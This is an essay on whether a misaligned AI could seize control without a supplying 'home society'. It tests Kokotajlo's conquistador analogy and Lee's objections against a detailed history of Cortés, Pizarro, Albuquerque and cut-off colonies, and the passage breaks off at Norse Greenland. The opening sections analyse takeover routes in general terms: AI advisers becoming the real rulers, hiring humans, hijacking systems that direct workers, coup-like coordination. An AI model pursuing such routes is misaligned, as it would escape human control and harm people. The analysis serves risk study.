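# Would-be AI conquerors without a home society

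## The conquest comparison and the missing home society

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world, or of so much of it that people cannot regain control. Anyone who thinks this is possible has to explain how software that starts with no army, land or money could do it. A common answer cites the early sixteenth century, when a few small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions overcame states far larger than themselves. A common objection is that Spain and Portugal raised the men, made the weapons and backed the expeditions, whereas an AI has no country of its own to do this. The country or people that sends out, supplies and backs an expedition is its home society, or metropole.

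In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, the columnist Ross Douthat (2026) likened present uncertainty about AI to European uncertainty about the Americas around 1500. In his comparison, AI corresponds to the unmapped continent rather than the conqueror.

### What an AI starts with

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model on huge quantities of examples and tasks, adjusting the numbers slightly each time so that the output scores better. Anyone who has the finished file can duplicate it at almost no cost. Each running session of the model is called a copy, or instance, and many copies can run from the same weights at once. Running them takes compute, meaning chips and the running time on them, as well as electricity and cooling. A duplicate file on a disk does nothing until it is loaded onto hardware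 that can run it.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The worry arises because training rewards behaviour rather than directly writing a goal into the system. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect trained systems to end up with goals other than those their training aimed at. Misalignment does not require consciousness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that developers train AI systems towards increasingly complex strategic behaviour, whether or not any experience accompanies it. The same paper cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses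 a large existential risk or that it poses none. The conquest comparison assumes misalignment and concerns how far such a system could get.

### Kokotajlo's three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo worked out the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A few months later, in a short talk titled *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described the belief that the post was meant to overturn. According to that belief, an AI will first appear in a laboratory with hardly any money or resources, so it could win only with godlike intelligence or technology, enough to make it stronger than the rest of the world combined.

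The counterexamples are the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, had to flee the capital, Tenochtitlan, when its people revolted, and captured it in 1521 with an army made up mostly of native allies. Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a time of civil war and epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, then ruled through puppets while crushing revolts. Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and, according to Kokotajlo, had done so by 1513.

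Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and quickly, even though it

- holds a minuscule share of the world's resources and power;
- has technology and cunning that are better than its enemies', but not by much;
- knows very little about the place when it begins;
- is busy fighting within its own ranks.

If so, a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less far-fetched than many people suppose. This is a claim about what can happen, without an estimate of how likely it is.

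In the talk, Kokotajlo also treats military takeover as a diplomatic process. A claimant persuades people to obey by becoming the ruler they expect everyone else to accept, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the starting size of the force matters much less than it seems to. Applied to AI, this suggests a contest between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers who turn out in the end to be the real rulers. The original post suggests that this might require no new physical technology, only better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda.

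In a few sentences on the home society, Kokotajlo claims that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". Spain and Portugal did send reinforcements, but nothing close to either nation's full strength. Cortés's men fought without regular resupply against an enemy on home ground. Their expedition was also illegal, and a Spanish force twice its size landed to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. Kokotajlo therefore sees the conquests as non-state groups conquering states, "so to speak".

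That passage shows that the expeditions used only a small part of what Spain and Portugal had, but not that they could have managed without it. It also counts only what arrived during the campaign and leaves out what the men brought with them, which is central to Kokotajlo's own explanation of the victories. He asks the reader to imagine that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all the Spanish equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. On his account, they would have lacked experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a hundred years taking ports and building forts around Africa, which is the kind of experience a home society accumulates and passes on.

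Kokotajlo hedges the conquest comparison more than people who borrow it tend to. The post begins with Kokotajlo's admission that he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and his warning that they prove nothing about AI. (By the time of the talk, he had read some history books and held the same overall opinion.) He also concedes that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences and some initial respect, and that Afonso had more reinforcements and support from home than they did. Critics had objected that Old World diseases accounted for much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's case best withstands the objection about disease, since neither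 plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But it is also the weakest example of conquest without home support, because Afonso was carrying out a plan made with the king of Portugal.

### Lee's reply

In a 2023 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that intelligence does not automatically lead to world domination, because control of the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. A reader answered that superior intelligence had let Europeans dominate the native peoples of North America. Lee replied that the example proves the opposite. He argued that Europeans were not inherently smarter and that, disease aside, their big advantage was the cannon and muskets they had brought from Europe. In his view, a party that landed without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to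 build guns or other metal tools from scratch.

Lee's point about weapons and Kokotajlo's thought experiment about the 500 warriors are more compatible than the conclusions Lee and Kokotajlo draw. Conquerors with only equipment or only experience would probably have failed. An AI trained on much of what people have written has plenty of the knowledge but none of the equipment, so it is closer to Lee's unarmed Europeans than to Cortés.

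Other readers suggested ways around the shortage. An AI could earn money at remote jobs and hire people to act for it, or it could take over systems whose instructions people already follow, such as the software that directs warehouse workers. Lee replied by supposing that the AI had a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asking what it would do next. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out that they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before it could have factories, and scattered secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something else, but expected governments to notice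 and stop any such project long before it became a global threat.

Lee returned to the point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lee accepts the book's argument that developers cannot make AI models reliably follow human instructions or values, but disputes how much power such a system would gain, since it would begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. Lee cites Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, who helped to win a world war but came out without significant political power, because their ideas needed resources that only governments could mobilise. None of the three was trying to seize power, so their careers are thin evidence of what a clever party could do if it tried.

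### The objection in premises

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Small expeditions conquered large states only because a home society had provided them with things they could not have made or replaced where they fought.
2. A misaligned AI has no home society. No separate population of AI systems sent it out, and none stands ready to supply it.
3. The chips, power and repairs it runs on come from the people it would have to conquer, and they can withhold them.
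4. Nothing else could do a home society's work for it before people noticed and reacted.
5. So a misaligned AI could not conquer them.

The strong form of the objection concludes, in line 5, that AIs without a home society could not carry out a conquest. The weak form concludes only that such a conquest would be slower or easier to stop. Lee's wording fits the weak form, since "decades" describes a delay, though a stranded party among hostile neighbours might not survive that long. Lee also told one reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and concluded that they should keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. On that view, premise 4 holds only as long as people act to keep it true.

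One clear case of conquest with no home society behind it would refute the strong form as a general rule, and one adequate substitute for a home society would refute it for AI. The weak form can survive several such cases because it concerns how often these attempts succeed and how long they take. People easily confuse both forms with a third, more modest conclusion, that Cortés and Pizarro are poor precedents for an AI takeover if premises 1 and 2 are right. That conclusion removes one reason to expect a takeover but gives no reason to think one is impossible.

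Premise 1 concerns outsiders, but insiders can also seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the coup of 11 September 1973, in which Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, as its precedent for sudden AI takeover. An army that stages a coup needs no home society overseas, because its pay, barracks and chain of command come from the state it overthrows. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole of that coup, but suggests that an AI might one day organise something similar by remote coordination. An AI working inside companies and government offices would also draw its support from the society it was trying to take over, so it looks more like the army than like invaders from overseas. Unlike the soldiers, however, it would lack bodies and rifles and would need its opponents to keep it running.

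The weak form allows for early attempts that fail. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay that extends the comparison, notes that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés had events gone slightly differently. It suggests that a group of AI systems afraid of being overtaken by rivals might likewise strike before it was strong enough and lose, perhaps after relying on human collaborators to make up the difference.

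### Six things a home society can supply

A home society provides six kinds of help, which an expedition need not get from one place. Cortés, for example, got most of his army from Mexico but most of his weapons from Europe. The wider term "supply base" covers whatever provides a conquering group with people, goods, knowledge and money, whether or not it is a home society.

- People. A home society sends the first soldiers and sailors and replaces the ones who die. An AI's nearest equivalent is more copies of itself, each of which needs compute.
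- Goods. These are the ships, horses, steel and gunpowder of Lee's reply. Gunpowder runs out, so an expedition needs a source of it as well as a first load. For an AI the corresponding goods are chips, electricity and spare parts, and later on machines that can act in the physical world.
- Knowledge. Pizarro's strategy resembled that of Cortés, and Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro had learned from it. Knowledge also includes the craft skill needed to repair a ship or cast a gun, much of which nobody writes down.
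- Motive. Something has to make people set out, and keep them at it when the venture goes badly. Niko_Movich, in *Niko_Movich's Quick takes*, a forum post, argues that the colonial comparison fails at exactly this point: scarcity and competition for territory drove the colonisers, whereas AI has no hunger for resources and produces nothing without a prompt. If that is right, the trouble lies deeper than a missing home society, because there would be no misaligned AI to worry about. But one prompt can set off a long series of actions, and training as well as the prompt shapes what those actions aim at.
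- Legal title. A commander who speaks for a king gets a hearing that a bandit does not, and can offer allies and subordinates something that looks like lawful authority. Cortés had the use of such a claim even while the Spanish authorities in the region were trying to arrest him.
- A reserve that survives a failed expedition. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed at between half a dozen and a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something like it, and added that Cortés and Pizarro very nearly did the same. Spain outlived those losses and could send others. For the same reason *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* gives the Aztecs no realistic chance in the long run against a determined European campaign, even had they destroyed Cortés. An AI whose attempt fails may have nothing behind it that people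 cannot find and switch off.

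## What Spain and Portugal supplied to their conquerors

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors managed more or less without support from home is easiest to check for Mexico, because Cortés reported how many men, horses and guns he had. He won with several times as many Spaniards as he had landed with. Most of the newcomers came from Spanish colonies in the Caribbean rather than Spain, and hardly any had set out to help him.

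### Men, horses and powder in Mexico

Cortés's reports to Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, appear in English in *Letters of Cortes* (1908). They need to be read with some care, because the historian Matthew Restall argues in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero* (2016) that Cortés wrote them to display his loyalty, and that the traditional story of the conquest grew out of them. But if Cortés wanted to look like a hero, he had no obvious reason to invent reinforcements, so his mentions of arriving ships are probably among the more reliable parts.

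The table's figures for Cortés's outward voyage come from National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016) and a textbook chapter, Kendall Hunt's *The Conquest of Mexico*. Those for his march inland come from an extract of his second letter, the American Historical Association's *Cortes Defends His Expedition*. For Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, the table gives the usual range of estimates.

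| Date | Event | Spaniards | Horses | Ships, guns and powder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1519 | Cortés leaves Cuba | 500 to 550 soldiers, about 100 sailors | 16 | 11 ships, a few small cannon |
| August 1519 | He marches inland | 300 foot and 15 horsemen; 150 men stay at Vera Cruz | 15, and 2 at Vera Cruz | He has scuttled his ships |
| Spring 1520 | Narváez lands from Cuba; Cortés defeats him and takes over his men | 800 to 1,400 | about 80 | 18 or 19 ships, with cannon |
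| 30 June 1520 | Flight from Tenochtitlan | Hundreds die | Most die | Cortés loses his cannon |
| Second half of 1520 | Two ships from Jamaica reach the coast in distress | about 30, then about 120 | 14 to 16 | Both ships in poor condition |
| Late December 1520 | Muster at Tlaxcala | 590 | 40 | 8 or 9 field guns, very little powder |
| Early 1521 | New arrivals at Vera Cruz | "many people" | Number unknown | One to three ships |
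| 28 April 1521 | Muster at Texcoco, beside the lake | Just over 900 | 86 | 18 guns, about half a tonne of powder, 13 new brigantines |
| July 1521 | A ship from Juan Ponce de León's failed Florida expedition | Unknown | Unknown | Powder and crossbows |
| 13 August 1521 | Tenochtitlan falls | | | Powder low again |

In the four months between the two musters, the Spanish force grew by half and the number of horses more than doubled. The doc.surf encyclopedia article *Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire* cites the historian Hugh Thomas for a total of about 2,500 to 3,000 Spanish infantry over the whole war. The soldiers of the first landing would then be roughly a fifth of that total. The article puts the Spanish dead at 1,800, more than three times the number of soldiers Cortés first brought. If those figures are roughly right, he would have run out of Spaniards without replacements.

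Most of the replacements came from the islands. Cuba supplied the first expedition and Narváez's. Cortés also sent money to Hispaniola to buy horses, guns and recruits, but the loss of three ships delayed the purchase. *History of Mexico*, an old narrative, describes the clearest case of direct supply from Spain, a ship that brought horses, arms and ammunition to Vera Cruz shortly before the siege. Spaniards had held the islands for less than thirty years, and had taken Cuba only in 1511–14. Earlier conquests had therefore created Cortés's supply base, although it still got its steel, its guns and most of its settlers from Spain.

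Kokotajlo is right that the authorities mostly opposed Cortés. Others besides Narváez also arrived with other plans. The Jamaica ships were going to settle the coast further north for a rival governor, and Ponce de León's ship was left over from a defeated expedition to Florida. The colonies supplied a steady stream of armed men looking for somewhere to get rich, and these men joined Cortés because he seemed to be winning.

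Nobody can say whether Cortés would have kept the Aztec capital if no one had followed him from Cuba. When Narváez landed, Cortés had been ruling through the captive emperor, Moctezuma, for months. While Cortés was away fighting Narváez, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and set off the rising that drove the Spaniards out. A note in *Letters of Cortes* repeats an early report that smallpox also came with Narváez. So the expedition from Cuba helped to cause the disaster, though men from Cuba then helped to rescue Cortés from it.

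In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that ships mattered more than the weapons and horses the Spaniards had with them, because ships could keep bringing reinforcements and the peoples of Mexico understood this. During the siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards after one battle, and many of Cortés's allies went home. Historians usually say the allies came back when an Aztec prophecy of victory within eight days failed. But Townsend points out that Cortés reports the arrival of Ponce de León's ship and, immediately afterwards, the support of all the surrounding provinces.

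That is suggestive, but the order of two clauses is weak evidence, and Cortés's letter also supports a different explanation. Just after the defeat, he sent part of his weakened army to rescue two groups of allies from their neighbours. Several hostile provinces submitted within days of the second rescue, and he reports their submission before he mentions the ship.

### Iron and skill

The Spaniards were short of ammunition for most of the war. On one reconnaissance, the archers and musketeers used up their arrows and powder against a single barricade. Cortés still had little powder late in the siege, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Construct Catapult Battering Ram*. His men built a catapult, and Aztec witnesses later recalled with some amusement that its stone fell almost straight down.

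The brigantines, small warships for the lake around Tenochtitlan, show more exactly what came from Europe. Cortés told the lords of Tlaxcala, the independent state that had become his main ally, that he could not take the city without these ships. A Spanish ship's carpenter, Martín López, directed the work with a few compatriots, while the Tlaxcalans did most of the labour and bore the cost. The iron, bolts, anchors, sails and rigging came from the ships that Cortés had scuttled. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, in *The Explorers, 1492-1774*, a soldier's memoir in translation, recalls that more than a thousand Indians carried this gear inland. Spaniards made the pitch in a nearby forest. To get the boats to the lake, more than 8,000 local people a day spent fifty days digging a canal over twelve feet deep and about half a league long.

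By weight, almost everything in that project was Mexican. But nobody in Mexico could have replaced the iron or the carpenter.

The Aztecs captured a cannon but had neither powder for it nor anyone who could work it, so they sank it in the lake. They also seem to have forced captured crossbowmen to shoot at the Spanish or to teach Aztec soldiers how, and the bolts went astray. This is about as close as the record comes to a test of Kokotajlo's thought experiment, in which local warriors receive Cortés's equipment. It supports Kokotajlo's doubts about how well they would fare, though captive instructors presumably made little effort.

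The Spaniards also knew more about the world than the people they conquered. Cortés could draw on earlier voyages. The introduction to *The Despatches of Hernando Cortes* describes one in 1517, which came from Cuba with three ships and 110 men. Moctezuma posted watchers on the coast and sent painters to record the Spaniards' numbers, but according to a later chronicle, his sages searched their books and traditions and found nothing to explain who the strangers were. Pizarro could question Cortés before invading Peru, where the Incas knew nothing about the fall of Mexico.

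Some of this dependence on Europe was short-lived. Within about three years of the victory, Cortés's men were casting bronze guns from Mexican copper and tin and making gunpowder with sulphur from a volcano. They could do this because they already knew how, and because the fighting was mostly over.

### Peru before and after Cajamarca

In November 1532, Pizarro's 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in an afternoon, far from any help. This is the best example of a small party acting alone, but even here, captains from Nicaragua had joined the party on the coast with men and horses.

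Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, reached Cajamarca in April 1533 with roughly 150 more men from Panama. The Spaniards set out for Cuzco, the Inca capital, only after he arrived. The original party was large enough to take an emperor hostage and collect a ransom, but Pizarro apparently did not think it could march through the highlands and occupy the country.

In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rose against them and besieged fewer than 200 of them in Cuzco. Kokotajlo notes that Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Pizarro wrote from Lima to ask Panama, Mexico and other colonies for help, and men and arms came by sea. Cortés himself sent supplies, so the Spaniards in Peru now drew some of their support from Mexico.

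Cuzco's garrison held out with the help of Andean allies, not the men who came by sea. These allies numbered under 1,000 at first and over 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles had changed sides. Manco's army was already shrinking when Almagro returned from an expedition to Chile in 1537 and took over the city. The men who came by sea later gave Pizarro the additional Spanish soldiers he needed to go back on the offensive and reconquer the country.

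### The yearly fleets from Lisbon

Afonso had by far the most regular support. In the early sixteenth century the Portuguese crown sent a fleet with soldiers, sailors and guns to India almost every year. The fleet left Lisbon in March or April, rounded Africa, crossed the Indian Ocean on the summer monsoon and usually arrived around September. Ships started home with pepper and other spices around the turn of the year, and the profits helped pay for the next fleet. Because the winds fixed the timetable, a commander who asked Lisbon for something could wait more than a year to get it.

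Afonso took the Indian port of Goa early in 1510 and lost it within months to the army of Bijapur, the sultanate that had ruled it. He retook it in November with the help of ships newly arrived from Portugal, some of which the king had meant for Malacca. He could recover that year because the next fleet was already on its way when he lost the city.

Kokotajlo's date of 1513 for the completion of Afonso's plan is too early. Afonso attacked Aden that year and failed, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. The fleet that came from Lisbon in 1515 brought his replacement as governor.

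Afonso had local help too. The ruler of Cochin gave the Portuguese a base, and a Hindu sea captain, Timoja, urged the attack on Goa and joined it. Afonso also encouraged his men to marry local women and settle, which might in time have given Portugal a population in India that could replace its own losses. But the ports were worth holding largely because pepper sold for a high price in Europe, so Afonso depended on Portugal for customers as well as ships.

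### Legal title

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, appointed Cortés in 1518 to lead what National Geographic describes as an exploratory mission. Velázquez then tried to stop him, but Cortés sailed anyway. He now needed authority from someone other than the governor. According to HistoryNet, he founded a town, Vera Cruz, on the Mexican coast and appointed a council, which authorised an expedition inland.

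A Spanish town could claim to answer directly to the crown, so Cortés gave up the commission he held from Velázquez, and the town council, acting in the king's name, made him captain and chief justice. The argument was circular, since Cortés had chosen the council members himself, and it would hold only if the king later agreed. The introduction to *Hernán Cortés: Second Letter to Charles V* explains that Cortés lacked legal authority and hoped a long account of his achievements would persuade Charles. Charles made him governor in October 1522, more than a year after Tenochtitlan fell.

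Cortés used the council again after the victory. A royal official, Cristóbal de Tapia, landed with papers appointing him governor. The councillors received the papers respectfully, said they would appeal to the king before carrying them out, and made Tapia get back on his ship. Written authority from Spain evidently mattered less than the army in Mexico, but nobody in that army felt free to reject it openly.

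Pizarro got the Spanish crown's permission before he conquered Peru. In July 1529 the crown signed a contract with him at Toledo that made him governor and captain general of Peru for life. His salary was to come from Peru's revenues, so the crown risked very little money on him.

Spain told native peoples that its right to rule them came from the pope. The University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519* notes that Alexander VI had granted Spain dominion over the New World in 1493. From 1513 Spanish commanders carried a text called the Requerimiento, or "requirement", to read aloud before they attacked. It told listeners about the pope's grant, demanded that they accept the Spanish monarchs and admit Christian preachers, and warned that war and enslavement would be their own fault if they refused. Many of them could not understand it. Cortés followed the same procedure in December 1520, when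 he sent a captain against two provinces with orders to demand that they submit as vassals and to make war on them if they refused.

This probably didn't persuade many people. By Cortés's account, the Tlaxcalans made peace after he burned more than ten of their villages. His claim to speak for a king may have been more useful once he had allies. When smallpox killed lords in Cholula and Tlaxcala, their people asked Cortés to approve the successors, and in Tlaxcala he did so in Charles's name. But they may simply have been deferring to the strongest man in the area.

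Legal title from the crown mattered most among the Spaniards themselves. In the 1540s Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled and took control of Peru. The crown sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with hardly any soldiers but the power to grant pardons. Gonzalo's fleet defected to him, and in 1548 much of Gonzalo's army deserted on the battlefield.

### What the men wanted

Few of the conquerors were salaried soldiers. According to *Debunking Columbus*, a review of Restall's work on the Marxists Internet Archive, Restall describes Columbus's men as untrained, unpaid "armed entrepreneurs" who did not serve in any king's army. The phrase also fits Cortés's men. Díaz del Castillo came to the New World at 22 to seek his fortune, and had five disappointing years before he joined Cortés. He recalled that before the night attack on Narváez, Cortés offered 3,000 pesos to the first man to lay hands on him,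 2,000 to the second and 1,000 to the third.

The conquistadors quarrelled constantly over shares. When they divided captives as slaves, they set aside the king's fifth first, then Cortés's fifth, then the officers' portions, and the ordinary soldiers complained that little of value was left. Some of Velázquez's friends plotted to murder Cortés before the siege, and he hanged the ringleader.

The biggest prizes were ones that only Spain could give. Pizarro's contract of 1529 raised to the gentry the few men who had stayed with him through the worst of an earlier voyage. Cortés acquired a coat of arms, and in 1529 he became a marquis. A band of men with no country would have had no use for a title and nowhere to spend much of their gold. Spain could motivate these expeditions without sending them anything, because the men expected to be rich and important in Spain or its colonies if they won.

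### Native armies and native labour

By Cortés's count, Pedro de Alvarado's division at the siege of Tenochtitlan had 198 Spaniards and more than 25,000 Tlaxcalan warriors. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses that native and Black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conflict as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Townsend agrees that without allies a few hundred Spaniards would eventually have starved or died fighting, but argues that Spanish technology kept the allies on their side.

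Neither the Spaniards nor the Tlaxcalans had managed to take the Aztec capital alone. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for generations without taking it, so the Spaniards probably added something that Tlaxcala lacked. When Cortés fled the city in June 1520, he probably had more Spaniards than he commanded a year later, but only a few thousand allies. In 1521 he had tens of thousands of allies, along with the brigantines, and smallpox had weakened the city.

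Two Spaniards whom Cortés had left at Chinantla, to the south-east, had local allies but no other support. For almost a year they heard nothing from him. The people of Chinantla, who were enemies of the Aztecs, believed that few or none of the other Spaniards had survived, and would not let the two men leave. They made one of them a captain, and he won most of his battles. Both men survived, but they were fighting their hosts' war.

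After the victory, native labour supplied much of what the conquerors would otherwise have had to import or buy. They obtained it mainly through the encomienda, a grant that entitled a Spaniard to the labour or tribute of a native community in return for protecting its people and teaching them Christianity. According to HistoryNet, Cortés had held one in Cuba, with thousands of labourers in mining and farming. He told King Charles that the Mexicans were so capable that it would be wrong to force them into service as had been done on the islands, but that the settlers could not support themselves without help. He first suggested paying the settlers out of royal revenue, but then gave them native communities anyway, citing the king's expenses and the debts from the war.

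The Spaniards also took over existing systems of tribute and left many local rulers in place. The Spanish crown spent very little on its American conquests, which soon paid for themselves, and most of the money flowed towards Spain. But Cortés's successors still needed more Spaniards, and the labour and tribute they received through encomiendas could not replace them.

### Winning and holding

The objection's first premise is that small expeditions could not have won without what a home society had provided. This holds for all three conquests, with two qualifications. The supplier was often a nearby colony rather than the mother country, and some of what mattered most did not depend on continued contact with either once the men had landed.

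- People. Cortés needed replacements to win. Pizarro needed none to capture Atahualpa, but he did need them to occupy Peru and to recover it after 1536. Afonso needed them constantly. Without new arrivals, the Europeans in each place would have depended more and more on the goodwill of their allies.
- Goods. Steel, horses and ships' fittings were indispensable for winning in Mexico. Powder was useful, but Cortés fought for long periods with hardly any. For holding the country, local workshops and native labour took over much of the supply. Portugal's ports went on needing ships and guns from Lisbon.
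- Knowledge. All three conquerors needed it to win, but it arrived in the heads of the men. A broken link with Europe would have cost them this only as those men died without training others.
- Motive. The prospect of reward in Spain or Portugal got the expeditions started. Afterwards, land, tribute and labour on the spot gave many of the men a reason to stay.
- Legal title. Cortés beat the Aztecs without a valid one. Holding was different, because conquerors with no common superior had no peaceful way to settle who was in charge. Pizarro and Almagro's followers fought a civil war over Cuzco even with a king above them.
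- A reserve. This is the easiest part to miss when looking only at the winners. In the years around Cortés's victory, native people routed one of the Jamaica governor's captains on the Pánuco river and drove Ponce de León out of Florida. Neither defeat threatened the Spanish presence in the Caribbean, and survivors and supplies from both ventures ended up with Cortés.

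## Colonies that lost contact with home

The Spaniards whom native people drove out of Florida in 1521 could sail back to Cuba, but other settlers had nowhere to retreat. Their ships had left, their backers were fighting a war or running out of money, and they had to live on what they had brought or could make. Most of them wanted to farm or trade rather than conquer anyone, so their histories are narrower evidence than the conquest of Mexico. They help show how long a group can last once its home society stops supplying it.

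### What runs out first

A colony cut off from home develops shortages in a rough order. Food, medicine and gunpowder run out within weeks or months. Iron tools, rope, sails and boats last for years, but every repair uses up metal or cloth, and few new colonies can make either. Specialists become scarce next. A settlement of a hundred people may have one smith, and if he dies without an apprentice, nobody can mend the tools even if there is iron. Marriage partners run short when the first children grow up, or immediately if nearly all the settlers are men.

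Settlers may lose hope of relief early or late in this order. They may give up while they still have food, or keep watching for a ship when they should be planting.

Few colonies lasted long enough to go through the whole sequence, so evidence about the later stages comes partly from models. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated populations divided into guilds, each with its own tools and no knowledge in common with the others. In a guild of 1,000 people, the number of known tools varied by less than 7 per cent once it stabilised. In a guild of ten, it fluctuated between zero and twelve. With their settings, ten guilds together knew more than an undivided population only if the total population exceeded 813. The exact figure means little outside the simulation, but in a colony with two carpenters and one smith, the guilds have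 far fewer than ten members.

The best evidence that small colonies needed marriage partners from outside comes from prehistoric islands. In *Life on the edge*, Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026) used climate and the population densities of recent foragers to estimate that Malta could have fed at most about 170 hunter-gatherers some 9,000 years ago. They cite estimates that foragers need a connected population of several hundred, or even more than 1,000, to survive in the long term. Yet foragers used Malta for at least a thousand years, so the researchers conclude that people must have kept crossing the 80 kilometres or more of open sea from Sicily.

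### Roanoke, 1587–1590

In July 1587 about 115 English settlers, including 17 women and several children, landed on Roanoke Island, off what is now North Carolina. They had meant to settle on Chesapeake Bay, but the ships' commander refused to take them any further, according to American Journeys, an online collection of early travel accounts. It was too late in the year to plant. The settlers insisted that their governor, John White, return to England for supplies, and he left in August.

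White then spent almost three years trying to return. England was at war with Spain, and the government kept ships at home to meet the Armada of 1588. He left that spring with two small vessels, but French raiders robbed them and he turned back. According to a National Park Service history, in March 1590 Walter Raleigh, the colony's sponsor, used his influence at court to free some privateers from a government order holding them in port. In return they were supposed to carry new colonists and their belongings, but the captains took only White and his sea chest. The ships reached Roanoke in August 1590 with no relief for the colony.

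When John White returned to Roanoke, the settlers had gone. He recalled in *John White Returns to Roanoke* that they had agreed to carve the name of their destination if they moved, and to add a cross if they were in distress. He found CRO on a tree and CROATOAN on a post, both without a cross. Someone had taken down the houses and built a strong palisade. Bars of iron, two pigs of lead and four iron guns lay in the grass, but the boats and the lighter guns were missing. White concluded that his people were safe on Croatoan, the home island of Manteo, an ally of the English. Bad weather and lost anchors kept him from going there to look.

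Some or all of the settlers may have joined Manteo's people. English objects found on the island fit that explanation, though trade could also have brought them there. The main group may instead have gone 50 miles inland, as White says they had been preparing to do before he left. Settlers at Jamestown, founded further north in 1607, heard that the Powhatan ruler had killed the survivors. Others have suggested that the colonists drowned trying to sail home. Hunger is a likely reason they left, since tree rings show that 1587 to 1589 were the driest three years in the region for about eight centuries.

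The absence of crosses and the dismantled houses suggest that the settlers left in good order, and some may have lived for decades. But the colony had still ended, because any survivors lived as guests in another society, much like the two Spaniards at Chinantla.

### Darien, 1698–1700

The Scottish colony at Darien, on the isthmus of Panama, was far stronger when it landed. The Company of Scotland sent five ships and about 1,200 people in July 1698. They arrived in November and built a fort with about fifty cannon but no fresh water, on land that Spain claimed. By the following March more than 200 had died, mostly of fever and dysentery, and for a time about ten more died each day. Much of their food had rotted. They had little money and few goods anyone nearby wanted to buy.

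William III ruled both Scotland and England, and did not want a quarrel with Spain. He ordered the English colonies not to supply the Scots at Darien, who had hoped to buy food from them. News of the order reached Darien in May 1699. A supply ship had run aground in Scotland before it reached the open ocean. The colonists had heard nothing from home, and most decided that nobody was coming. They left in June. In August, 300 more settlers arrived on two ships and found the place deserted.

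The main second expedition, of about 1,300 people, landed at the end of November. In February 1700 the Scots attacked and beat a Spanish force gathering nearby. Spanish ships and troops then closed in, fever returned, and the Scots surrendered at the end of March. About 2,000 people died in the two expeditions.

Many Scots blamed the king. His order closed off the nearest source of food and helped to destroy the first colony's morale, but hundreds had died before the colonists learned of it. Fever and bad provisions would have done great damage anyway, and Spain ended the second colony by force.

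Jamestown failed about as badly as Darien did, but the colony survived because relief ships came in time. In the winter of 1609–10, hunger and disease left only about 60 of its settlers alive. The survivors abandoned the fort in June 1610, met an English relief fleet on their way down the river, and went back.

### Norse Greenland

Farmers from Iceland settled Greenland around 985, and their descendants lived there for more than 450 years. At its peak the colony had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, in two settlements on the west coast. They raised sheep, goats and cattle, hunted seals, and traded walrus ivory and hides to Europe for iron and good timber, which were scarce in Greenland.

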